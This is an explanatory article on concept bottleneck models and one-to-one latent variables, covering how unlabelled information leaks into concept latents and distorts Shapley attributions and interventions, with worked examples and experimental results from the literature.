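# Matching each latent variable to one human-labelled concept, and what this does for the reliability of interpretability tools

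## What it means for a latent variable to stand for one concept

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can check, how a trained machine learning model arrives at its output. A neural network computes its output through a long series of intermediate numbers. With many interpretability tools, a researcher picks one of these numbers, gives it a name such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and uses that name to describe what the model is doing. The name can be partly wrong. A number that rises when a bird has black wings may also rise when the bird is large or sits in front of a forest, and an explanation that mentions only wings will then mislead readers with no sign that anything is missing. One proposed remedy is to make each number correspond to only one concept that people have labelled.

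In the usual example, a model predicts a bird's species from a photograph. It first computes *latent variables*, or latents, each of which is a number or a small group of numbers. The last part of the model, the *head*, turns the latents into a species. Suppose that one latent varies with wing colour and another with body size. A *concept label* is a person's annotation of such a property, for instance that the wings in this photograph are black. The wing latent is a *one-to-one latent* if it contains all the information in the black-wing label and no other information about the photograph. Any additional information is *unlabelled information*, and researchers call its presence in a latent named after a concept *leakage*.

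### The concept bottleneck model

Most of the debate concerns the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived from earlier work on recognising faces and animals. An encoder g maps the input x to k latents, one for each labelled concept. A head f then predicts the answer from those latents alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A designer can turn almost any network into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to match one concept's label. Koh and colleagues did this for 11,788 bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They also did it for 36,369 knee x-rays, where the model predicts the severity of osteoarthritis from ten graded findings such as bone spurs.

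Training adjusts a network so as to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures error, and a CBM has two of them. The concept loss measures the gap between each latent and its concept label. The task loss measures the gap between the final answer and the correct one. In *independent* training, the encoder learns from the concept loss alone, while the head learns separately to predict species from the true concept labels; the two halves meet only at test time, when the head has to work with the encoder's predictions instead. *Sequential* training fits the encoder in the same way and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions. *Joint* training fits both halves at once to a weighted sum:

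task loss + λ × concept loss

In joint training, the weight λ sets how much predicting the concepts correctly counts. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

On the bird photographs, the jointly trained CBM misclassified 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for a standard network without concept labels. All three kinds of CBM got only about 3% of the concept labels wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute joint training's advantage over the other two methods to its freedom to modify the concepts to improve the final answer. That freedom is also a reason to doubt that each variable still stands for the concept it is named after. The design has spread nonetheless, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100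 papers on it.

The form in which concepts reach the head also matters. A *soft* concept is a continuous score, such as 0.93 for "black wings"; a *hard* concept is the same score rounded to yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) sorts CBMs by this criterion alone. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) also define the terms by training mode. Their hard CBMs are trained independently and their soft CBMs jointly, so results for "soft" models in different papers may not be about the same kind of model. Suppose black-winged birds score 0.97 in forests and 0.93 over water. Both scores mean "yes", but a head that receives them unrounded can use the difference to distinguish forest from water. Rounding removes that difference but does not fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei, Clark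 and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can jointly capture much about the data.

### Attribution and intervention

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for a number that a model computes among the values used to compute it. In a model with named latents, researchers use it both to credit parts of the input for a latent's value and to credit the latents for the output.

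The usual way to show how an input affects a latent is a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence. Saliency maps for a model's final output are known to be ambiguous. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a red sports car. The map highlights the car's pixels but doesn't show whether the model responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew maps for single named latents, which should be easier to interpret, and found that the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird instead of just the wing, under both joint and independent training. They suspected that the saliency methods might be at fault. The labels may also be at fault, because Koh and colleagues had cleaned the bird annotations by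 majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same attributes. An encoder could therefore predict the wing label by recognising the species from its head or feet.

From latents to output, the simplest case is a head that computes a weighted sum. The score for a species is then the sum of each latent multiplied by its weight, and Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, take the list of weights and latent values as the explanation of a prediction. For more complicated heads a common choice is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built into a method called SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the credit for latent j as

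credit(j) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

Here p is the number of latents, T runs over every set of latents that leaves out j, and val(T) is the payoff from the latents in T alone, roughly the output one would expect if only those were known. The formula averages what latent j adds over all the orders in which the latents could become known. Together with a baseline, the credits sum exactly to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method meets this condition and two others. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proof leaves open how to define val, and the choice affects the result.

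For a weighted-sum head, a latent's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its current value and its average. If the wing latent has a weight of 2, an average of 0.4 and a value of 0.9 on this photograph, its SHAP value is 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.0.

*Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) combined both kinds of attribution on retina scans. An ordinary saliency map gave weight to the top and bottom edges, where many scans have trim marks that can identify the patient. This suggested that the model was using these marks as a shortcut. Attribution from the latents to the diagnosis instead gave weight to two latents that the researchers had matched to the saturation and the curvature of the outer retina. They concluded that the model did not use the trim marks, but this holds only if those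 two latents carry no information about the marks.

An *intervention* overwrites a latent with the value that a chosen concept label implies and then reruns the head. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one latent and watch the predicted severity change. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues substituted the true grade, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error in predicted severity from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-step scale. On the bird data, the inputs to the sequential and joint heads are raw scores, which have no natural value for "yes", so the researchers set the score to its 95th percentile in the training data for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no".

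Editing a latent changes what the model computes, so correcting a "swelling" latent can improve a diagnosis of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis. In newer concept bottleneck models (CBMs), a concept's latent may be a vector with a scoring function attached. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines an intervention on such a latent as replacing the vector with one that has the desired score.

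### The argument for one-to-one latents

An attribution tool assigns a number to a latent variable, and users interpret that number as a fact about the corresponding concept, for example that black wings made the model more likely to predict a particular species. This interpretation is valid only if the latent variable encodes nothing except that concept.

Suppose the wing latent also responds to trees, so that for the same bird against open sky its value would have been 0.7 instead of 0.9, and its credit 0.6 instead of 1.0. Then 0.4 of the credit that the tool assigned to "black wings" came from the forest. The tool's arithmetic is correct and Shapley's conditions hold in full, but the latent is misnamed because "black wings" describes only part of what it responds to.

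A latent can predict its concept accurately and still encode other information. Koh and colleagues proposed concept accuracy as an estimate of how well the latents match the true concepts. This works for hard concepts, because a rounded prediction that is right on every possible input is identical to the label. It fails for soft concepts, which are not rounded. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) observes that the concept loss forces a latent to contain all the information about its concept but does not stop it from containing anything else. In the extreme case, a latent could encode the entire photograph and still achieve a perfect concept loss, provided that the label could be recovered from the latent.

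The consequences go beyond attribution. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from a predicted "increase in tremors". If that score is highly predictive of the disease, a doctor may infer that tremor and Parkinson's are correlated in the data, but the score may be predictive because of other information it encodes.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade latent. A clinician who then corrects the grade also overwrites those signs, which changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade. Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of an intervention, since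 the label does not determine what value to give a latent that encodes more than the labelled concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that the field has no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability, so nobody can test the claim that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" until its proponents specify what they mean. This objection is strong against that broad claim but weaker against the argument about inference, which needs no general definition because it concerns only whether the black wings deserve the credit they were given. That argument doesn't establish how large the errors in credit are. A latent that carries a little information about forest makes them small, and researchers have to measure how much leakage real models contain.

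In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues allow several latent variables to stand for the same concept. They rule out only variables that blend concepts, such as one that mixes head tilt, hair colour and nose size. The reader of an explanation must also know the concept. In a later paper, the same group points out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

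### When a reading is robust

A reading of a latent is robust if it stays true when circumstances change, and four kinds of change matter.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fully interpretable to a user if two procedures give the same answer for every input. In the first, the user runs the model and translates its answer into human terms. In the second, the user translates the model's variables into human terms and reasons from there. Checking every input is infeasible for raw images, since even 100 black-or-white pixels allow 2^100 images, about 10^30. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. Checking these instead works only if the answer depends on the image through the concepts alone and the translation preserves each concept's meaning. For example, "red" may be translated into Latin as "rubrum" (red)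 but not as "unum" (one).

The concept loss doesn't determine what a latent encodes besides its concept, so two training runs with the same setup could reach equal concept accuracy while their latents encode different additional information. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a related instability when they added a spare latent for a concept they had left unlabelled. The spare latent did not consistently align with that concept across random trials.

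The data can also change between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error reached 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs. Concepts helped because many species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training. But the CBMs' error on the concepts was about 7%, double the rate on the original photographs. Some of that rise may come from the artificial images, but a rise would also be expected if the latents partly encoded the background.

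Finally, someone can intervene by changing a latent variable and seeing how the prediction changes. They might conclude that "without the bone spur, the model would have predicted mild arthritis", which is true only if changing the latent removed the bone spur and nothing else.

### Naming latents afterwards or building in the match

Researchers can attach a concept to a latent either after training or before it. After training, they can look for units that already behave like the concept. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that names a unit after the concept whose presence it best discriminates, and includes a test of statistical significance. The latents of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active latents out of a large dictionary, are also named after training. Alternatively, researchers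 can choose the concepts first and train the latents to match, as in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes CBMs as having a unique neuron for each concept.

Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from the activations of a standard network. On the bird images, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, against 3% for the CBMs. Even a good probe would not have allowed a clean intervention, because it is unclear how to edit the activations to change one concept without changing the others. Building the match in during training therefore makes a concept easier to read and to change separately, but it does not by itself keep other information out of the variable, as the soft scores show.

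Before the CBM paper, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) proposed two ways to match latents to labels while controlling the remaining information, in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*. The first places an invertible "lens" over an existing model, which preserves everything in the old representation, and trains the new latents to have a simple linear relation to a small set of labels. The second trains the representation from scratch to be as informative as possible about the labels while compressing away the rest of the input, which may make the model worse at reconstructing the data.

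Two years later, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer required each factor to vary with "one and only one interpretable concept" and stay constant under all other variation. Their network is also invertible, so it must keep the information left out of the concept factors, which it stores in a residual factor. For coloured handwritten digits, "digit" and "colour" each have a factor, and the residual holds everything else about the image that the original model had encoded.

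## The theory: when a latent carries its concept and nothing else

To show that a latent carries its concept and nothing else, researchers need a way to count what a variable carries. Information theory counts it in bits. The *entropy* of a variable, written H, measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks. If p runs over the probabilities of the possible values, then

H = − Σ p log₂ p

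A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is usually right.

*Mutual information*, I(A;B), is the average amount by which learning B reduces the entropy of A. It is symmetric, and it is zero only if A and B are independent. If B determines A, I(A;B) equals the entropy of A. *Conditional mutual information*, I(A;B|C), is the average reduction in the entropy of A from learning B when you already know C.

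### The labelled part and the unlabelled part

Let X be a photograph, C its label for black wings, and Z the wing latent that the network computes from X. One can count the information that Z shares with the photograph and the label together in two ways, starting either with the label or with the photograph:

I(Z; X and C) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

I(Z; X and C) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;C|X)

The term I(Z;C|X) is zero, because the network computes Z from the photograph alone, and for someone who has the photograph the label adds nothing about Z. Setting the two lines equal gives

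I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

The information the latent carries about the photograph splits into a labelled part, I(Z;C), and an unlabelled part, I(Z;X|C). Federici, Dutta and colleagues derived this split for task labels in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (2020) and called the parts "predictive" and "superfluous". *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of learning without labels, credits the split to them.

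*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) applies two definitions to each latent separately, and a one-to-one latent meets both. A latent Z is *sufficient* for its concept C if I(C;X|Z) = 0, meaning that once Z is known, the photograph X adds no information about the label. It is *minimal* if I(Z;X|C) = 0, meaning that once the label is known, the photograph adds no information about Z.

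Accurate concept predictions show only that Z is sufficient for C. If a user can read the label off Z without error, no uncertainty about C remains and I(Z;C) is at its maximum. Almudévar and colleagues show that training on the concept loss maximises only this quantity, so the unlabelled part of the information in Z can take any value from zero up to H(X|C), the uncertainty about the photograph that remains once the label is known.

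They also give an equivalent form of minimality, which they later use to build a training penalty. It requires the distribution of Z given the photograph to equal the distribution of Z given only the label. If the encoder is deterministic, meaning that it always computes the same value from the same photograph, then Z can take only one value for "black wings" and one for "not black". A soft score that ranges from 0.93 to 0.97 across black-winged birds violates this condition, however accurate the score is. An encoder that adds random noise can satisfy it with a continuous latent, provided that only the noise makes Z differ from one black-winged bird to the next.

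Minimality also matters for robustness. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) proves that a sufficient representation is insensitive to nuisances if and only if it is minimal, up to a residual that is generally small. A nuisance is variation in the input that has no bearing on the label, such as the background in photos of a bird whose wings look the same against any background.

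### Three coins

Suppose that each photograph amounts to three independent fair coins. C1 is whether the wings are black, C2 is whether the bird is large, and U is whether the background is forest. Annotators have labelled C1 and C2 but not U. The model's task is to report whether the photograph shows a forest, so the correct answer is U. Training has produced these latents:

Z1 = C1 + 0.2U

Z2 = C2

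Z1 takes the values 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.2 equally often. Rounding it to the nearest whole number gives C1 every time, so concept accuracy is 100% and Z1 is sufficient. Four equally likely values have 2 bits of entropy, and because the encoder is deterministic, both bits are information about the photograph. The label accounts for 1 bit, and the other, unlabelled bit is U.

A flexible head can predict "forest" when Z1 is 0.2 or 1.2 and "no forest" when Z1 is 0 or 1, which makes it right every time. A head limited to a single cut-off on Z1 is right 75% of the time, because the forest and non-forest values alternate. No head could be right more than 50% of the time if it were given the true labels C1 and C2 instead of the latents.

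The size of the offset doesn't change the number of unlabelled bits. With 0.001U in place of 0.2U, Z1 would still carry 2 bits and a flexible head could still score 100%, although adding a little random noise to Z1 would then hide the forest almost completely. The number of unlabelled bits is therefore an upper limit on what a head can exploit, and how much of that it uses depends on its flexibility and on noise.

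Now let a user ask which concept deserves the credit for the model's accuracy. Take the payoff val(T) in Shapley's formula to be the best accuracy that a head can reach from the latents in T:

| Latents available | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| Z1 only | 1.0 |
| Z2 only | 0.5 |
| Z1 and Z2 | 1.0 |

Adding Z1 raises accuracy by 0.5 whether it is added before or after Z2. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, the entire gain over guessing, and that of Z2 is zero. Wing colour contributes nothing to this gain because it is independent of the answer, but a user who relies on the latents' names will conclude that black wings account for all of it.

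The result doesn't depend on using accuracy as the payoff. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) applies Shapley values to a model's predictive power and shows that, for the best possible model under the usual classification loss, the payoff is the mutual information between the answer and the available variables. With this payoff, Z1 gets 1 bit of credit, all of it for its unlabelled bit.

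Intervention fails too. When a user overwrites Z1 with the true value of C1, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the user is only confirming a concept the model had already predicted correctly. The overwrite sets Z1 to exactly 0 or 1, and the head predicts "no forest" for both values.

### When concepts go together

Real concepts are rarely independent, so even a one-to-one latent usually carries information about other concepts. Suppose that black-winged birds live mostly in forests, so that U agrees with C1 in 90% of photographs, and that a better training method has produced a perfect one-to-one latent, Z1 = C1. Knowing Z1 lets someone guess U correctly nine times in ten and reduces the uncertainty about U from 1 bit to 0.47, so I(Z1;U) = 0.53 bits. The black-wing label carries exactly the same information about the forest, so none of this counts as leakage.

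| How often U agrees with C1 | Z1 | Unlabelled information in Z1 | Accuracy | Credit to Z1 | Accuracy after overwriting Z1 with C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C1 + 0.2U | 1 bit | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 50% | C1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | C1 + 0.2U | 0.47 bits | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | C1 | 0 | 90% | 0.4 | 90% |

Correlation between the label and U makes the leak smaller in bits, because the label already contains part of the information in U. It also makes the attribution less wrong. At 90% agreement, the leaky latent receives an attribution of 0.5, and the label alone would have received 0.4 of that. Intervention doesn't improve in the same way. The head trained on the leaky latent responds only to the 0.2 offset, so overwriting Z1 still reduces accuracy to 50%, even though the label alone could give 90%.

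Almudévar and Ortega make the same point with an example. A latent that encodes only the shape of a banana also carries information about colour, since bananas are usually yellow. An older definition of a *disentangled* representation, one that keeps the factors behind the data apart, requires each latent to capture at most one factor. When factors are dependent, no latent can meet that requirement and also be fully informative about its own factor. Almudévar and Ortega instead ask what information a latent adds once its own factor is known. They prove that a minimal latent adds none about the other labelled factors or about nuisances. They also prove that a latent is sufficient exactly when the representation as a whole contains everything about the factor and the other latents add nothing further about it.

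They argue that checking for other concepts and for nuisances one at a time is not enough, because a latent may depend on a combination of them. For example, suppose the coins are independent again and Z1 = C1 + 0.2D, where D is 1 if C2 and U differ and 0 if they match. Given C1, Z1 is independent of C2 and of U separately, so a test for either one finds nothing. But Z1 still contains one unlabelled bit, D, and a head that also has Z2 = C2 can use it to work out U every time. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for each latent, because neither helps predict U without the other. "Large body" receives half the credit even though Z2 is perfectly one-to-one. A leak in one latent can therefore distort the credit given to a clean one.

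The split also depends on the quality of the labels. Suppose annotators misjudge wing colour at random in 10% of photographs. A latent that tracks the real wing colour carries 1 bit but shares only 0.53 bits with the recorded label. The other 0.47 bits count as unlabelled information, even though they are only about wing colour. No latent could be both sufficient and minimal for such a label. Some of the leakage that researchers measure on real data may be a harmless result of labelling errors.

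### Why the labels are needed

Many researchers hoped to find the separate factors behind the data without labels. Most used the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that learns to compress each input into a few latents and rebuild the input from them. They added a penalty that pushes the latents towards statistical independence. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no such method can succeed without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

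The idea is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose that wing darkness w and body size s are independent, and that both follow the standard bell curve. Define two mixtures:

a = (w + s) / √2

b = (w − s) / √2

The mixtures are also independent of each other and follow the same bell curve, and they determine w and s. A network that first undoes the mixing can therefore generate the same photographs from a and b as another network generates from w and s. A training method that uses only the photographs cannot distinguish the two codes, even though every latent in one of them blends wings with size. The theorem extends this to two or more independent continuous factors, whatever their distributions. There are infinitely many codes in which every latent depends on every factor while the distribution of the latents stays the same. The coins have a similar ambiguity, since "C1 differs from U"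 is also a fair coin independent of U.

The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They add that success is still possible where the real world has structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without ground-truth labels.

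Naming the latents afterwards has the same difficulty. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, note that the order of a VAE's latents changes between training runs, and that nothing indicates what an informative latent encodes. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), matching learned concepts to annotations can work only if the network has already recovered the true concepts, up to their order and a reversible recoding of each. In its example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. If the network gives each digit its own label, such as 8 for every 4, a researcher can correct the labels with a lookup table, but if it outputs 6 for two different digits, no renaming will separate them.

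Other assumptions can partly replace labels. Federici and colleagues use two views of the same object, such as photographs from different angles, and assume that each view contains everything relevant to the label. Anything the views do not share is then irrelevant to the label, so the network can discard it without seeing a label. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, need labels only for the final answer, such as the disease in a chest x-ray. They assume, among other things, that the relevant features vary independently among patients with the same disease, and they prove that their method then recovers those features. They also show that good predictions alone don't suffice, because a simpler version of their model can predict optimally while its latents are arbitrary linear mixtures of the true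 features.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that hidden concepts can be identified without assuming anything about their type or the form of the model, provided the classes in the data are diverse enough. It also reviews weaker guarantees, such as recovering the space of concepts up to a linear transformation. That guarantee is too weak for one-to-one latents, because a and b above would satisfy it as a linear transformation of w and s.

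Even when a method recovers the true factors, they have no names. Taeb and colleagues consider their model fully interpretable only when the true features make sense to an expert in the field. A concept label selects one code among the many that fit the data and connects it to something a person already understands.

### Alignment with a person's concepts

Counting bits does not measure how a latent encodes its concept. A body-size latent could assign 0.7 to a 20-gram bird, 0.1 to a 21-gram bird and 0.9 to a 22-gram bird, continuing in no order across all sizes. It would be unreadable even if it carried all the information about size and nothing else.

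In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues start from the reader instead. A set of latents is *aligned* with a person's concepts if the person could transfer the names of those concepts to the latents without changing their meaning. They picture someone with a row of knobs, one for each factor in the world, and a display that shows the latents. Turning the wing-colour knob should make it obvious which latent to call "wing colour". In the simplest version, where each factor can change without affecting the others, every latent that is meant to be interpretable must have the form

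Zj = μj(Gj, Nj)

Here Gj is the factor matched to latent j, Nj is independent random noise, and μj is a function that satisfies the second of these conditions:

- While someone holds the matched factor fixed, the latent does not respond to forced changes in any other factor. Every interpretable factor must also have at least one latent.
- As the matched factor increases, the average value of the latent always rises or always falls.

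Marconato and colleagues prove that a latent is disentangled exactly when it doesn't respond to other factors. Alignment is stricter because it also requires the latent to only rise or only fall as its concept increases, which rules out the scrambled size latent. For a yes-or-no concept and a deterministic encoder, this requirement adds nothing beyond sufficiency, because a latent with two different values must either rise or fall from one to the other.

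In the coin example, Z1 = C1 + 0.2U is not aligned, because changing the forest background shifts Z1 by 0.2. Z1 = C1 is aligned even when forests and black wings usually occur together, because intervening on the background does not change the wings.

The difference between minimality and alignment matters when two properties always occur together. Suppose that every black-winged bird in the data sits in a forest and no other bird does. A latent that responds to trees and ignores wings then carries exactly the information in the black-wing label. It is sufficient and minimal on these data, but it is not aligned, because it would fail to respond to a black-winged bird over water. Minimality depends only on the distribution of the photographs, whereas alignment also covers changes not yet observed. Testing alignment therefore requires photographs in which the factors vary separately, and natural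 data may not contain them.

They also prove that aligned latents cannot leak. If the answer depends only on factors outside the labelled set, and those factors can be set independently of the labelled ones, then the best predictor that uses aligned latents does no better than one that ignores them.

The definition needs an extension for concepts that influence each other. Heating metal changes its colour, and a person who understands this would not call a latent "temperature" if changing it had no matching effect on the colour latent. Marconato and colleagues handle such cases with *block-wise* alignment, in which a group of latents corresponds to a group of related concepts. The latents in a block may mix that block's concepts, provided that a person can still follow the conversion. For example, a network might encode an object's position by angle and distance instead of height and width.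 The mathematics cannot determine which conversions people can follow, so Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines concept alignment as computing which settings of the model's parameters are probable given a set of true concept labels. Like the concept loss, this condition guarantees only agreement with the labels.

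### The objection that labels are too coarse

In *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020) argue against tying latents to label values. A label such as "young" summarises many visible features of a face, and that one word isn't enough to redraw a particular young face. If a VAE's "young" latent equals the label, the remaining latents must hold the details of youthfulness for the network to rebuild the image. Those details are then mixed with the details of every other label.

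When latents equal labels, a user editing an example can switch "smile" on or off but cannot make a smile slightly wider, and switching it on always produces the same change, although people smile in many ways. Joy and colleagues add that none of the usual tasks requires latents to equal labels. Predicting a label needs a classifier that reads the latents, generating an example needs a way to draw suitable latents for a chosen label, and editing needs a rule for changing them.

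Their alternative gives each label its own group of latents. The classifier for "smile" uses only the smile group, so that group must hold the information needed to predict the label. A separate set of latents holds whatever belongs to no label. The network rebuilds the image from all the latents rather than from the labels, so it can preserve details such as the width of a smile.

By the definitions above, the smile group is sufficient and deliberately not minimal. The objection is convincing for generating and editing images, because a latent with two possible values cannot represent a range of smiles. For attribution, how convincing it is depends on what the user takes a latent's name to mean. Suppose that U in the coin example is instead whether the wings are glossy or dull, and the task is to detect gloss. Every number stays the same: one unlabelled bit, a credit of 0.5 for Z1, and a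 fall to 50% after overwriting. The credit is now correct if the user takes Z1 to mean "the look of the wings", but it is as wrong as it was with the forest if the user takes Z1 to mean "black wings", which is what it is labelled.

The quantity I(Z;X|C) cannot separate these cases, because it includes information about both gloss and forest, neither of which is labelled. Block-wise alignment can, because it allows a group of latents to represent a rich property but forbids the group to respond to unrelated ones. Joy and colleagues also want this separation, but their classifiers do not guarantee it. Restricting the smile classifier to the smile group forces information about smiling into that group, but does not by itself keep information about hair colour out. As with a single latent, the group can be sufficient without being minimal. Broadening the concept's name also does not make interventions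 that use the label well defined, since "smiling" does not specify how wide the new smile should be. A designer who wants both the detail and a well-defined intervention has to label the detail, for instance by grading smiles by width.

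## Experiments with known ground truth: how unlabelled information misleads attribution

Attributions for real photographs are hard to prove wrong because nobody knows how much a concept such as "black wings" contributes to a prediction. Some researchers therefore invent the data, as in the three-coin example, so that they know what each concept can contribute. Others train a head on the true concept labels and treat its performance as the most that those labels can supply. If a model does better with latents named after the same concepts, the latents must contain information beyond the labels.

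### How researchers discovered the problem

In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues used the second method on the knee x-rays. For each of the ten findings, they trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) with that finding as the only concept. They compared these with a "concept oracle", a head that receives the finding's true grade. The oracle's typical error in predicted severity ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the finding, while the jointly trained CBMs' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. For the tenth finding, the error was 0.80 with the true grade and 0.44 with the latent named after it, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint CBM with all ten findings. An attribution tool would have attributed the whole prediction to that finding, because the model had no other latent.

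On the bird photographs, they used R² to compare the credit that different heads gave to each concept. An R² of 1 means that two sets of credits agree perfectly. The R² with the oracle was 0.47 for the sequential CBM and 0.24 for the joint one, and the R² between the two CBMs was only 0.07. Leakage may not explain all of the disagreement. Many bird attributes occur together, so two heads can spread their weights differently over the same information.

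Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, reasoning that an encoder trained without the task labels is not optimised to encode information about them. Their x-ray results already gave some reason to doubt this explanation. The sequential CBM had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten findings and tied on the other. The differences were small, but predicted labels should not be more useful than the true labels.

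Mahinpei and colleagues soon showed that sequential training leaks too. They took images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no 4s or 5s. Their two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", so both labels were "no" for every image and carried no information. They trained a small encoder on these labels alone, froze it, and then trained a head to predict from the encoder's two soft scores whether the digit was odd or even. With the true labels, a head could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. With the soft scores, it was right on 69% of new images. A Shapley attribution would divide the extra 19 points between "is 4" and "is 5", although the correct credit for both is zero.

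They explain this by the way a classifier scores an input. The classifier places a boundary between inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, and the score depends on an input's distance from that boundary. Two images that are clearly not 4s can still lie at different distances from it. The score therefore encodes where an image lies in the data, and other properties vary along the same direction. In the digit test, the "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most, and the "is 5" score correlated at −0.67. That component alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

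The mechanism is easier to see when the encoder has examples on both sides of a boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues also made a dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, the encoder's scores with 95.9% and the raw features with 99.3%. The encoder had hardly changed the geometry of the data. When they squeezed its scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the answer were the same in both versions, so the concepts' apparent usefulness depended partly on whether the output layer squeezed the scores.

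The concepts do not even need a meaning. For another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of digit images and labelled each image by the side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
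| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. The gap between the hard and soft columns, which grows from 3 points to 14, is evidence of leakage in the strict sense. The hard column alone is not, because even a meaningless label can happen to be informative about the answer. Accuracy with hard concepts barely rises between 50 and 100, while accuracy with soft concepts continues to improve.

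### When a concept is missing

A real list of concepts usually omits something that matters. Mahinpei and colleagues built a case in which they knew exactly what was missing. They drew three numbers, x, y and z, independently from a bell curve centred on zero and turned them into seven input features, such as sin(x) + x. The three concepts are whether each number is positive. The answer is "yes" if at least two of the numbers are positive, so each concept deserves a third of the credit.

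Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If only x and y have labels, the answer is settled when the two labels agree and depends on z when they differ. From these labels alone, the best possible accuracy is 75% and the best AUC is 0.875, and a network trained on the two true labels reached both figures. A joint CBM with latents for only x and y reached an AUC of 0.999, so it must have passed information about z through those latents. Each latent did predict whether z was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a one-to-one latent would have had an AUC of 0.5.

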